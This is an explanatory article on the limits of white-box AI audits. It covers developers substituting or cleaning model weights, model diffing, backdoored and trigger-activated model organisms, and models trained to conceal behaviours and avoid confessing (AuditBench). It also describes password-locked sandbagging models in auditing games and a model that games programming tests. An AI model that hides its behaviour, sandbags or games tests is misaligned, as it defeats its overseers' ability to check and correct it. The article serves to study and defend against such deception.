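# Hidden and Substituted Model Weights: Can a White-Box Audit Be Trusted When the Developer May Be Dishonest?

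## What does a white-box audit examine, and how could it examine the wrong thing?

In a white-box audit, an outside auditor can inspect the numbers inside an AI model as well as the answers it gives. Most outside audits rely only on the model's answers to the auditor's questions. The numbers provide a second source of evidence, which matters because a model can behave well on every question in a test and badly on one that nobody thought to ask.

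The developer of a closed commercial model is normally the only party that holds its weights, so the auditor examines whatever copy the developer provides. The auditor can then reach a correct conclusion about one file while the public uses another. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists among its unsolved questions how anyone could verify that the audited version of a model is also the deployed one.

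### What is inside the file

A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers that multiply and add, and ends with a probability for each word that could come next. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what each layer does to its input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a company can keep its weights private, give some users limited access or let anyone download them. The activations are the intermediate values the model computes while processing a particular input. They change with each input while the weights stay fixed, so an auditor who has the weights can compute the activations for any input.

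A training program produces the weights by having the model predict some text, measuring the error, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. The copies of the weights that engineers save along the way are called checkpoints. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data, usually a much smaller set that teaches it to behave in a particular way. The checkpoint where fine-tuning starts is the ancestor checkpoint of the resulting model.

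An auditor cannot tell how a model behaves just by reading these files. A checkpoint with a hidden behavior looks like one without it, because both consist of billions of decimals, so the auditor has to infer the behavior by experiment.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The usual terms for an auditor's level of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as some activations or the probabilities behind each word. White-box access lets the auditor fine-tune the model and see all of its weights, activations and gradients, which measure how a small change in an input or a weight would change the output.

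An auditor with access to gradients can search systematically for inputs that trigger bad behaviour, where a black-box auditor has to guess. She can also use weights and activations to try to work out what particular parts of the model compute, and fine-tune a copy to see whether a dormant ability comes back. Casper and colleagues also warn that if an audit relies only on the model's answers, a developer who knows the tests can correct its behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

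They separately define "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Its boundary with white-box access is loose. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count training data as part of white-box access, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that white-box auditors typically do not get it. This matters to a suspicious auditor because a file of weights does not record where it came from. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, most outside evaluators still work with black-box access and with information they often cannot verify.

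Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, ran a small simulation of one kind of cheating to test how much seeing inside a model helps an auditor detect it. They trained 1,500 simple classifiers, each sorting an input of five numbers into one of two classes. When queried, the simulated developer reports the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the answer flips but still looks plausible. A second neural network, the detector, then tries to separate honest responses from manipulated ones. Its score runs from 0.5, which is guessing, to 1, which is perfect separation.

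When the detector saw only the reported class, it scored about 0.50 however much data or computing power it had. Adding the model's raw numerical score raised the average by 0.08, and the last internal layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Detection therefore depended on access to the model's internals, though even with that access the detector was, on average, far from certain. The set-up also made the auditor's task easier in one respect, because the activations came from the right model but the wrong input, which left a mismatch to find. A developer who hands over a different model would avoid this mismatch, since that model's activations would fit the queries.

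*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access should be the minimum in any audit because queries yield concrete evidence about the system under audit and show how it would behave in practice. That holds when the auditor queries the service that customers use. White-box work usually happens on a copy somewhere else, so it can examine a model more deeply but be further removed from what the public uses.

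Under what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights, which protects the developer's trade secrets. But if the analysis runs on the developer's server, the auditor also has to trust that the server used the correct weights.

### One model on its way to the public

Suppose a company trains a model called Tern, with 70 billion weights. Base training takes months and produces a series of checkpoints, and the company picks the last one. It then fine-tunes this base model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. During one round of fine-tuning, somebody adds a few thousand conversations, unknown to anyone outside the company, that teach Tern to steer shoppers towards a sister company's products.

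In June an auditor arrives to look for this kind of hidden behaviour. The company copies a checkpoint into a secure room, and the auditor spends three weeks on it, finds nothing and signs a report. Engineers then prepare Tern for public release. At 16 bits per weight the model takes up 140 gigabytes, so they round each weight to one of the few values that 4 bits can express, which shrinks the file to about 35 gigabytes. They load this compressed copy onto the company's servers and add a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see), filters on inputs and outputs, and perhaps an adapter (a small set of extra weights for one customer). The weights in use and everything around them make up the deployed system.

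The audit can fail at three points on this route. Before June, the company could train Tern further to weaken the signs an auditor looks for while keeping its bias towards the sister company. The auditor would then receive the true file but find no sign of the bias.

The company could instead leave Tern alone and hand over a cleaned checkpoint, a copy altered or chosen so that an auditor will not find what the real model contains. This may take no technical skill, since the company might already have a sibling of Tern that was fine-tuned from the same base without the tainted conversations. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar failure that involves no deception, which they call portfolio blindness. Developers keep many checkpoints, customer versions and internal research models, and an audit can establish that the best-behaved of them is under good control while a riskier one goes unexamined.

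The last opportunity comes after the report. In July the company could load different weights onto its servers and present them as the audited ones. This is weight substitution, and it can be partial. *CertClaim* (2026), which proposes a way to check which model a paid coding service uses, allows for a dishonest provider that serves a substitute in only a fraction of sessions and adapts to the auditor.

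For the auditor's report to tell the public anything about Tern, three claims have to be true:

1. The evidence claim: the weights still carry the evidence. If the model has a hidden behaviour, something in its weights or activations gives it away to the tools the auditor has.
2. The candidate claim: the weights are the developer's real candidate, the model it means to release or use, and no cleaned checkpoint has taken their place.
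3. The deployment claim: the audited weights are the weights that serve users.

These claims can fail separately. If the company trains away the signs of bias, then submits and deploys the resulting file, the candidate and deployment claims are both true, but the audit still misses the bias. If the company instead submits the version without the bias, the auditor's tools may work correctly and find nothing because that file has no bias to detect.

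The candidate and deployment claims overlap. Proof that the company uses the audited weights to answer every user would serve most of the candidate claim's purpose. But it would not help an auditor who works before release, when there is no public service to compare with, and it would not cover models that the company runs only for its own staff.

Even the deployment claim covers only the weights, while users interact with a whole system. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for cases where the checkpoint stays the same but the system around it changes. Adding a tool or loosening a filter, for example, can change the risk considerably without changing the weights.

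### A dishonest developer and a deceptive model

Auditors may face two kinds of deception, which need largely different remedies. In Tern's story, the company deceives the auditor. A model can also give deceptive answers itself, even when an honest developer has supplied the right file. For example, it might perform below its real ability on a test of dangerous skills, which Brundage and colleagues expect to become more likely as systems grow more capable.

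Goyal and colleagues treat the two as separate audit tasks. To study the model's own deception, they trained detectors to tell lies from honest answers in replies from four large language models. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. White-box access helped a great deal. A detector with 100 example conversations and one internal layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by one with 3,000 conversations and no internal layers. Detectors with the most data and the fullest access averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on, but fell to 0.67 on new types.

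However strong such a detector is, it reads the activations of the model being audited, so it cannot reveal that the company serves a different model. Even a perfect proof that the audited and deployed weights match would not make a deceptive model any less deceptive. A model that deceives on its own puts the evidence claim in doubt, but a dishonest developer can undermine all three claims.

### Substitution and honest mismatch

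A mismatch alone does not prove bad faith. Tern's engineers compressed the model only to save money, but the rounding changed nearly every weight in the file. Developers have many ordinary reasons to change the models they serve, and Reuel and colleagues note that developers often replace hosted models without notice.

Whether such a change breaks the deployment claim depends on what the parties agreed to call the same model. *FARE* (2026), a study of image-generation services, defines the certified system as a pair, *G* = (*M*, *Π*), where *M* is the checkpoint and *Π* is the procedure for producing images from it, including the number of processing steps and any later editing. Under its strict contract, a change to either part counts as a violation. *CertClaim* instead allows an honest provider to use any configuration from an authorised set. It takes this approach because the earlier methods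 it tested either flagged honest providers for permitted changes or missed models derived from the claimed one, and loosening the tolerance did not fix both problems.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. Such a change is no safer for users than a deliberate one, but the resulting mismatch is easier for an auditor to find, because a careless company leaves evidence in its records, while a dishonest company writes its records to mislead the auditor.

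Auditing standards treat this difference as one between error and fraud. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At the second, they gather direct evidence and check that the model they examine is the one in use, but assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. At the third, they get white-box access to all models, but this still does not protect them from sophisticated deception. They must also assume that their monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Only the fourth level is meant to hold against a well-resourced company that takes every chance to cheat, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that it was not yet feasible.

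### What the developer controls

A realistic opponent holds every checkpoint, including those the auditor has never heard of, and writes the training logs and documentation. It owns or rents the machines, so it chooses the system prompts, the numerical format of the weights and the settings that govern how the model picks its words. It may also control the terms of the auditor's visit. Goyal and colleagues recount that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the three outside researchers who investigated worked at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved.

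Any method of verification must rely on something the developer cannot alter. The obvious candidates are the auditor's own computers, her choice of tests, and values that the developer has already published and cannot retract unnoticed. Verification also assumes that the developer cannot break standard cryptography or forge the secret keys that a chip maker builds into its processors. The assumption about chips is weaker because the processors sit in a building the developer controls. Brundage and colleagues concede that even at their third level, auditors could miss a compromised hardware supply chain. At the fourth, they would have auditors take sample chips apart to look for tampering.

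*CertClaim* has the auditor compare a reseller's model with a reference for how the genuine model behaves, taken from either a public checkpoint or the model maker's service. When the suspect is the maker of a closed model, the auditor has no independent reference, because the same company supplies both the model being audited and the reference.

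## What traces does fine-tuning leave inside a model?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which changes its activations, often even on text unrelated to the training. An auditor who has both the fine-tuned model and its ancestor checkpoint can subtract one from the other and study the difference, a method researchers call model diffing. This helps because a model's activations on a sentence mostly reflect the sentence itself, and subtraction cancels out much of what the two models share.

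Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) introduced a simple version, the Activation Difference Lens, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* and tested it on model organisms. Researchers deliberately train these models to have a known hidden behaviour to check whether an auditing method finds it.

### Subtracting one model from another

The auditor starts with 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, chosen without regard to the fine-tuning. She runs each passage through both models and records the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). For each position *j* she averages the difference over all the passages:

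δⱼ = average of [hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(ancestor)]

Here h is the list of numbers the layer produces at that position. The result is five lists, one per position, which she can interpret in two ways.

One way is to turn δ into words. A language model's last step converts activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a technique called the logit lens applies that step directly to δ. A related technique, Patchscope, inserts δ into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever it has just read, and the auditor notes which words come out. The other way is steering, in which the auditor adds a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers an unrelated question. This exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning added, so the answer becomes more like the training material.

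This example simplifies Tern, the model with a hidden bias towards a sister company's shops, by giving its activations three numbers instead of thousands. All the values are invented.

| Passage | Ancestor | Fine-tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The river froze early" | (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) | (2.1, −0.2, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.8, −0.1) |
| "Parliament met on Monday" | (−1.0, 0.5, 1.5) | (−1.1, 1.5, 1.6) | (−0.1, 1.0, 0.1) |

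The average difference is δ = (0, 0.9, 0). Suppose the model's last step stores "shop" as (0.1, 1.0, 0.2), "river" as (1.0, 0.1, 0) and "Monday" as (0.2, −0.3, 1.0). To score a word, the auditor multiplies its entries by the matching entries of δ and adds the products. "Shop" gets 0.90, "river" 0.09 and "Monday" −0.27, so "shop" comes first although neither passage mentions shopping. If she had scored the fine-tuned model's activations on the river passage without subtracting, "river" would have come first with 2.08 and "shop" last with 0.09.

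To illustrate steering, suppose a request for a joke produces the activation (0.5, 0.1, 0.8). "Monday" then has the highest score, 0.87, and "shop" scores 0.31. Adding twice δ changes the activation to (0.5, 1.9, 0.8), which raises "shop" to 2.11 and lowers "Monday" to 0.33, so the joke is likely to be about shopping. This example ignores the further layers that a real model has between the middle and the output.

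The difference between a fine-tuned model and its ancestor can plainly show what fine-tuning taught the model. One model organism had learned a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Here the difference decoded to words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When Minder and colleagues steered the model with that difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it produced something about cat coffee.

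### What an agent could work out from the readings

Minder and colleagues tested 33 organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned a false fact, such as incorrect rules for baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six were trained on harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or money, which also made them behave badly on other subjects. Another six were trained to play a guessing game in which they had to hide a secret word, and the last was the cat model.

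To avoid relying on their own reading of the word lists, the researchers had a GPT-5 agent interpret them by forming and testing hypotheses. The agent received the decoded words and some steered answers, and could ask both the fine-tuned model and its ancestor a few questions. A second agent, used for comparison, could only ask questions. A third language model, which was given the true training aim, graded each agent's final description from 1 to 5. For the false-fact organisms, a 2 meant that the agent had found the broad topic, and higher grades required specific facts.

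| Agent | Questions allowed | Organisms graded 2 or more | Organisms graded 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difference readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With difference readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Questions only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with readings was more than twice as good at naming the broad aim and about 30 times better on details. The second ratio is less impressive than it sounds because the other agent almost never succeeded, and even the better agent failed to give a detailed description for 70% of the organisms. Every organism also had a planted training aim that the agent was told to find, whereas an auditor of Tern doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

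A model trained on cake recipes can show signs of cake even while it processes a sentence about parliament. Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting is the cause. If every training document concerns the same subject, the model can reduce its error by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along δ with the ancestor's values. The model then predicted its own training documents less well, so the trace had been useful there. On unrelated text, two of the three models they tested made better predictions after the replacement. In the third, a Gemma model, fine-tuning had shifted the activations so much that replacing them along any direction did some damage, which obscured the result.

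### When the traces fade

If that explanation is right, broader training should leave weaker traces, and Minder and colleagues found that it did. They compared three ordinary chat models with their base models and detected no clear trace of the chat training. The trace was almost absent in models that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food or satellite images, although the agent could sometimes still describe the training. Diluting an organism's training documents with unrelated text also weakened the trace, but in some cases the model then learned the false facts less well.

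Tern's bias came from a few thousand conversations during general fine-tuning, so it resembles the broad case more than the cake recipes. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested on a larger scale how much it matters how a model is trained. They trained 61 organisms from two small models of about a billion weights each. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in conversations about the military.

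A stronger quirk may be easier to find whatever the training method, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Earlier collections such as AuditBench lacked this control. The quirks also rarely appeared out of context (in 0.14% of unrelated answers on average). Even so, the readability of the quirk varied widely with the training method, the source of the training data and the underlying model. The order of the training data made little difference, which suggests that the variation was not just noise.

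One of their seven training methods comes close to Tern's history. They took a stage of a model's original training in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, worked the quirk into some of the pairs, and reran the stage. The resulting models were usually among the hardest to read. Another 96 variants were made by distillation, which means training a fresh model on another model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues examined these with activation oracles, language models that can answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles revealed the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on directly trained models and 16.3% of attempts on distilled ones.

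Their results complicate the explanation based on narrow and broad training. Adding unrelated data made the quirk clearly harder to read in two of eight comparisons, clearly easier in two and no different in four. The models were small and the quirks harmless, so it is unclear how far the exact figures apply to a commercial system. But a tool's success on one set of model organisms evidently does not predict its success on another set with the same behaviour.

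Fine-tuning a model towards a narrow aim may not leave a readable trace either. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model to make biased choices on medical exam questions, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman. They kept only models that showed the bias often enough, then applied the Activation Difference Lens and scored the output from 0 to 1, where 1 means that none of the decoded words related to the planted aim. Every training recipe without added chat data scored at least 0.989, while organisms that Szablewski and colleagues had trained on documents about baking scored only 0.75 to 0.78. An auditor who relied on this method alone would have found the baking models and cleared nearly all the medical ones.

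Wang and colleagues checked whether the models whose biases were easier to detect had anything in common. Across 163 medical organisms, another white-box tool detected more of the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of +0.49). It detected less of the gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational skill (−0.40). These correlations point in opposite directions, so an auditor can't use a model's general competence to judge how far to trust a test that finds nothing.

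### Comparing weights or answers instead

An auditor who has both weight files can also subtract one set of weights from the other, ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(ancestor), without running either model on any text. ΔW is a set of large tables of numbers, and standard algebra can extract from each table the few directions in which the change acts most strongly. If a table's output is added to the stream of activations that later layers use, the auditor can decode those directions into words, much as she decodes δ.

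*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that the fine-tuned model and its ancestor give to every possible next token on general text, and ranks the tokens whose scores fine-tuning has raised. This doesn't require weights or activations, but it does require access to the ancestor and the full table of scores, which a public chat service may not provide.

Separate groups developed these methods and tested them on different organisms, with different measures of success. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ran them on the same models. They built five versions of a 4-billion-weight model, each with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a certain trigger switches on. One version mentioned whales in 94% of its answers when the question contained a code phrase, and never in its answers to test prompts without the phrase. Even extensive ordinary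 questioning is unlikely to expose such a model. Yet *Diff Mining* put "whale" at the top of its list, because the training had slightly raised the word's probability on ordinary text as well. With the simplest decoder, the Activation Difference Lens ranked the first whale-related word 131st. A decoder that accounts for how later layers transform an activation raised it to second.

The strongest single method applied the same improved decoder to the weight difference. Its first ten words included one connected with the hidden behaviour in 11 of 12 test settings. Petrowitsch and colleagues also report that no method they tested withstands every adaptation by a developer who anticipates it.

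Word lists leave much of the interpretation to the reader. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an attempt to have a model express the activation difference in sentences instead. The method does not yet work as well as the Activation Difference Lens on models trained on harmful advice, partly, it seems, because the sentences focus too much on the format of the text and too little on its subject.

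### Telling a harmful change from an ordinary one

Every fine-tuned model differs from its ancestor, so finding a difference proves little. For each backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same questions, trigger included, but with normal answers throughout. Two apparent detections then failed to hold up. Refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked high for a model whose backdoor turned off its refusals, but they ranked just as high for its control, which had also trained on refusals. A method for finding the trigger also ranked it just as high in a model where the trigger did nothing. A real auditor has neither such a control nor a list of target words, whereas the researchers already knew which words to look for when they measured the ranks.

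Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, counted false alarms. The paper considers a company that lets customers fine-tune its models. A malicious customer could upload training examples that each look harmless but together teach the model to assist with crimes. An auditing agent could read the customer's training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run safety tests on it. The agent then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score. The test set contained eight published attacks and five benign fine-tunes.

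At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of audits of innocent models, the agent detected 56.2% of the harmful models when it had all its tools, 23.1% when it had only the training data, and 1.4% when it could only question the two models. Many of the harmful models misbehaved only when a request took a special form, which the agent could learn from the training data.

At these rates, a company that screened 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 100 were harmful, would catch about 56 of the harmful jobs and wrongly flag about 99 others. Human reviewers could probably handle 155 cases, but most of the flags would be wrong. Some of the wrongly flagged jobs would be innocent ones that had weakened the model's safeguards by accident.

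### The ancestor also comes from the developer

Model diffing relies on the assumption that the ancestor model is harmless. Egler and colleagues make this assumption, and Petrowitsch and colleagues also assume that the auditor holds the ancestor's weights. Those assumptions are reasonable for a company that audits its customers, since the company trained the original model itself. They are also reasonable when a developer has built on a publicly available model, because the auditor can download her own copy.

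With Tern, the company under suspicion supplies both files. If the checkpoint it calls the ancestor already has the bias, then both models have it and subtraction removes it. In the example with three numbers, the 0.9 that pointed to the shops would shrink to nearly zero, and the auditor would find only traces of any harmless training done afterwards. Even if the ancestor is genuine, the company could supply a cleaned checkpoint as the other file, and the comparison would correctly show no bias in it.

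The auditor can check part of the developer's account herself. Minder and colleagues cite earlier research showing that fine-tuned weights stay remarkably close to those they started from, so she should be able to notice when two files have no common history. But she could not learn from closeness what training the supposed ancestor had already been through.

The auditor may do better to ask for an older ancestor, from well before the period she suspects, because it is less likely to include the tainted training. Minder and colleagues compared ten of their false-fact organisms with the base model from before chat training, instead of the chat model they had fine-tuned. The trace was fainter, but the agent's grades did not drop significantly. However, each organism was narrowly trained on a single false fact, and a bias introduced during general fine-tuning could easily be lost among the other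 changes.

An auditor who has no ancestor model for comparison has to examine the model on its own. Szablewski and colleagues found that their tools generally worked better with a reference model than without one, and they point out that many frontier models have no natural reference. Where one does exist, only a record that identified the exact file before the audit could show that the developer has handed over the right one.

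## Do white-box tools still work on a model trained to hide something?

Most of the models in those comparisons had a hidden behaviour but were not trained to conceal it. The company behind Tern could train Tern to deny favouring the sister company when an auditor asks. Even if the company then handed over the real weights, the audit would work only if the auditor's tools could still find evidence of the favouritism in them.

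In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models for testing auditing tools. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours and has been trained not to confess to it.

### Fifty-six models and one investigator

Some of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery, show up in almost any conversation. Others appear only with a particular subject or user. One model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

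Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, and taught it each behaviour in two ways. They trained one version on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour, for instance as something researchers had noticed during an evaluation.

At this stage many of the models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers used other AI models to draw out confessions and rewrite the answers without them. The milder of two treatments trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers. The harsher one also trained it to avoid the original confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of teaching them and these two treatments gave 56 models, all of which still showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

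An AI agent then investigated each model. In all 13 configurations it could chat with the model and change the model's system prompt, and in 12 of them it had one additional tool. The agent submitted ten guesses, and a language model counted the investigation as a success if any guess matched the real behaviour. There were 16 investigations for each model and configuration, or 11,648 in total.

Five of the tools were white-box. Two steered the model's activations, one towards honesty and the other towards the state the model is in when it begins a confession. The logit lens and activation oracles turned activations into words. The fifth, a sparse autoencoder, broke activations down into thousands of features, each labelled with the kind of text that triggers it.

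With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Whether the white-box tools improved on that depended on how the model had been made:

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | Little change, at about 34% |
| Documents | Harsher | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
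| Conversations | Harsher | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

The models in the harsher group had learned only what not to say; nobody had trained them against the white-box tools. Even so, an agent with a white-box tool did worse on them, on average, than an agent without one. This is not very surprising for the two steering tools, which work largely by drawing out admissions.

The best tool overall was a black-box one, with a success rate of 58.0%. A second language model wrote up to 100 varied scraps of text, and the model under audit continued them as plain text, outside the chat format. This worked very well on models that had learned from documents (86.6% after the milder treatment and 82.6% after the harsher one). But it failed on the hardest group, the models that had learned from conversations (as Tern learned its bias) and then had the harsher treatment. No tool beat plain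 chat by more than 2.1 points on that group, and nine of the twelve did worse than plain chat.

The label "black-box" can be misleading here because the tool doesn't look at activations but does rely on bypassing the chat format. A public chat service may not allow that, while an auditor who holds the weights can always do it. Access to the weights can therefore be valuable even when the auditor never looks inside the model.

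The scoring is also generous. If an auditor gave Tern's company ten accusations and only one was right, the report would be of little use. Every model in the collection had something to hide, so the results don't include a rate of false accusations.

Since the benchmark appeared in February 2026, other researchers have done better on parts of it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a new version of the honesty-steering tool. On the models trained on documents, including those that had the harsher treatment, the investigator found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours with the new version, 35% to 39% with the original, and 42% to 44% with no steering. The activations therefore contained evidence that the original tool used poorly. The comparison leaves out the models trained on conversations, which are the hardest group, so it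 is unclear whether better steering would help with them.

*WaXup* (2026) instead trains models to report behaviours they have learned. On smaller versions of the AuditBench models, with 14 billion weights, this method beat its baseline in all four combinations of teaching method and treatment.

Some audits may fail because the test model seldom shows the behaviour it was trained to hide. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller models for this problem before using them. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the unmodified model did. The screening did not cover the larger models behind the success rates above.

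### Evidence that the agent could not use

One of the AuditBench models expresses scepticism about AI regulation when specific laws come up. On the version trained on documents with the milder treatment, the agent identified this bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. The autoencoder's labels mentioned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask the model about AI policy until its answers showed the bias.

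Another model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returns the expected test results without solving the problem. The autoencoder surfaced features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which is close to the hidden behavior. The agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for cheating.

A tool can produce relevant evidence without making the investigation more successful, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Often the agent didn't use the tools it had. In two thirds of the runs that offered the basic plain-text tool, the agent never called it. At other times a tool's output misled it. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time on those, which helps explain why its success rate with the steering tool fell to 22.3%.

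The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use the same tools more effectively, and much stronger models have come out since. A better investigator would probably have followed up the programming lead. But even a better investigator would not have helped where the tool produced nothing relevant, as with the model that praises Anthropic staff, where none of the white-box tools helped.

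### Human teams

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues published an auditing game in which teams of people investigated a model that had been trained to conceal its objective. The objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model's answers during training. Three of four teams found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Goyal and colleagues add that the successful teams had access to the weights and the training data, while the team that failed could only query the model.

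The comparison between teams cannot show how much the weights contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data. The result is therefore weaker support for white-box access than it is often taken to be. The data may have mattered a great deal, since the agent that Egler and colleagues tested caught far more harmful fine-tunes from the training data alone than from questions alone. Tern's company is unlikely to hand over the tainted conversations, so Tern's auditor would probably do worse than the successful teams.

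The teams also had no innocent models to rule out, as Taylor and Bloom point out in *auditing games for sandbagging paper*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, included innocent models when it ran its own games with the research group FAR.AI on sandbagging, in which a model hides its true abilities during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

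A red team prepared five models. Two of them did worse than they could on certain tests unless the input contained a password, which let the organisers verify the hidden ability. The other three hid no ability, although two behaved oddly in ways meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were hiding an ability. They had the weights of all five models and, for comparison, a small model they knew to be honest, but they had no training data and did not know which original models the red team had started from.

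In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, in this case to separate honest statements from dishonest ones. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. These were its estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging:

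| Model | What the red team had made | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Innocent, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Innocent copy of the comparison model | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Its first report recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release. The team was 95% sure that Yew was sandbagging, but Yew was the same model the team had been given for comparison, with layers that did nothing added to make it look larger. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated its estimates, because the rules counted a sandbagger as caught only at 90% confidence or more, but the team's judgement was still worse than chance.

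The probes had correctly indicated deception in Cedar. Its deception scores were high across many tests, and no other model's scores were so consistently raised. But the blue team could not establish what the probes were measuring and largely ignored them. It had some reason to, since double negatives triggered the probes in Baobab and Oak whether or not the model was being dishonest. Maple's scores looked high only because the team had compared them with too few ordinary conversations. After the game, the researchers found that the probes didn't work at all on Oak, whose scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password.

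The most effective method was to train each model on a single correct answer to a test question and measure how much its score improved. This restored the hidden ability in both sandbaggers, but the team ran out of time to try it on the hacking exercises. Later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score on those exercises by about 35 percentage points. The method can also produce false alarms. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, which kept it under suspicion. Because the method requires a task with a right answer, it would suit a hidden skill better than a hidden preference such as Tern's.

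Taylor and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, but only after they knew which models were sandbagging. They found features related to errors and refusals in the sandbagging models. However, the strongest feature in the unmodified Llama was also related to refusing a request, even though that model had refused nothing. An auditor who saw only that model might well have wrongly concluded that it was sandbagging.

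Ten models, including those from a practice game, and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate. Both sandbaggers also came from the same Llama model and were directly trained when to underperform. Taylor and Bloom give reasons why direct training could make them harder or easier to catch than a model that develops such a strategy on its own. This difference matters less when the developer is dishonest, because such a developer would use direct training.

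### Lies, false reports and very small models

Goyal and colleagues used far more models in their simulation of a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the internals was decisive, and the auditor could not make up for lacking it with a larger detector or more queries. A larger detector rarely helped, and queries beyond about 100 per model added little.

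They especially value the layer nearest the input, which probably keeps information about the query that later layers discard. They also argue that faking many layers of activations is harder for a developer than flipping an answer.

The same may not hold for frontier models. Each simulated classifier had fewer than 900 weights, compared with Tern's 70 billion. Because each classifier took only five numbers as input, its first layer came close to repeating the query, which made a response to the wrong query fairly easy to spot. The detector was also trained on about 1,050 other classifiers with the same architecture, whose false responses were labelled, and nobody has a thousand labelled copies of a frontier model.

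The same paper's results for language models look different. For lie detection, the layer nearest the output provided almost all the benefit. It raised the detector's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

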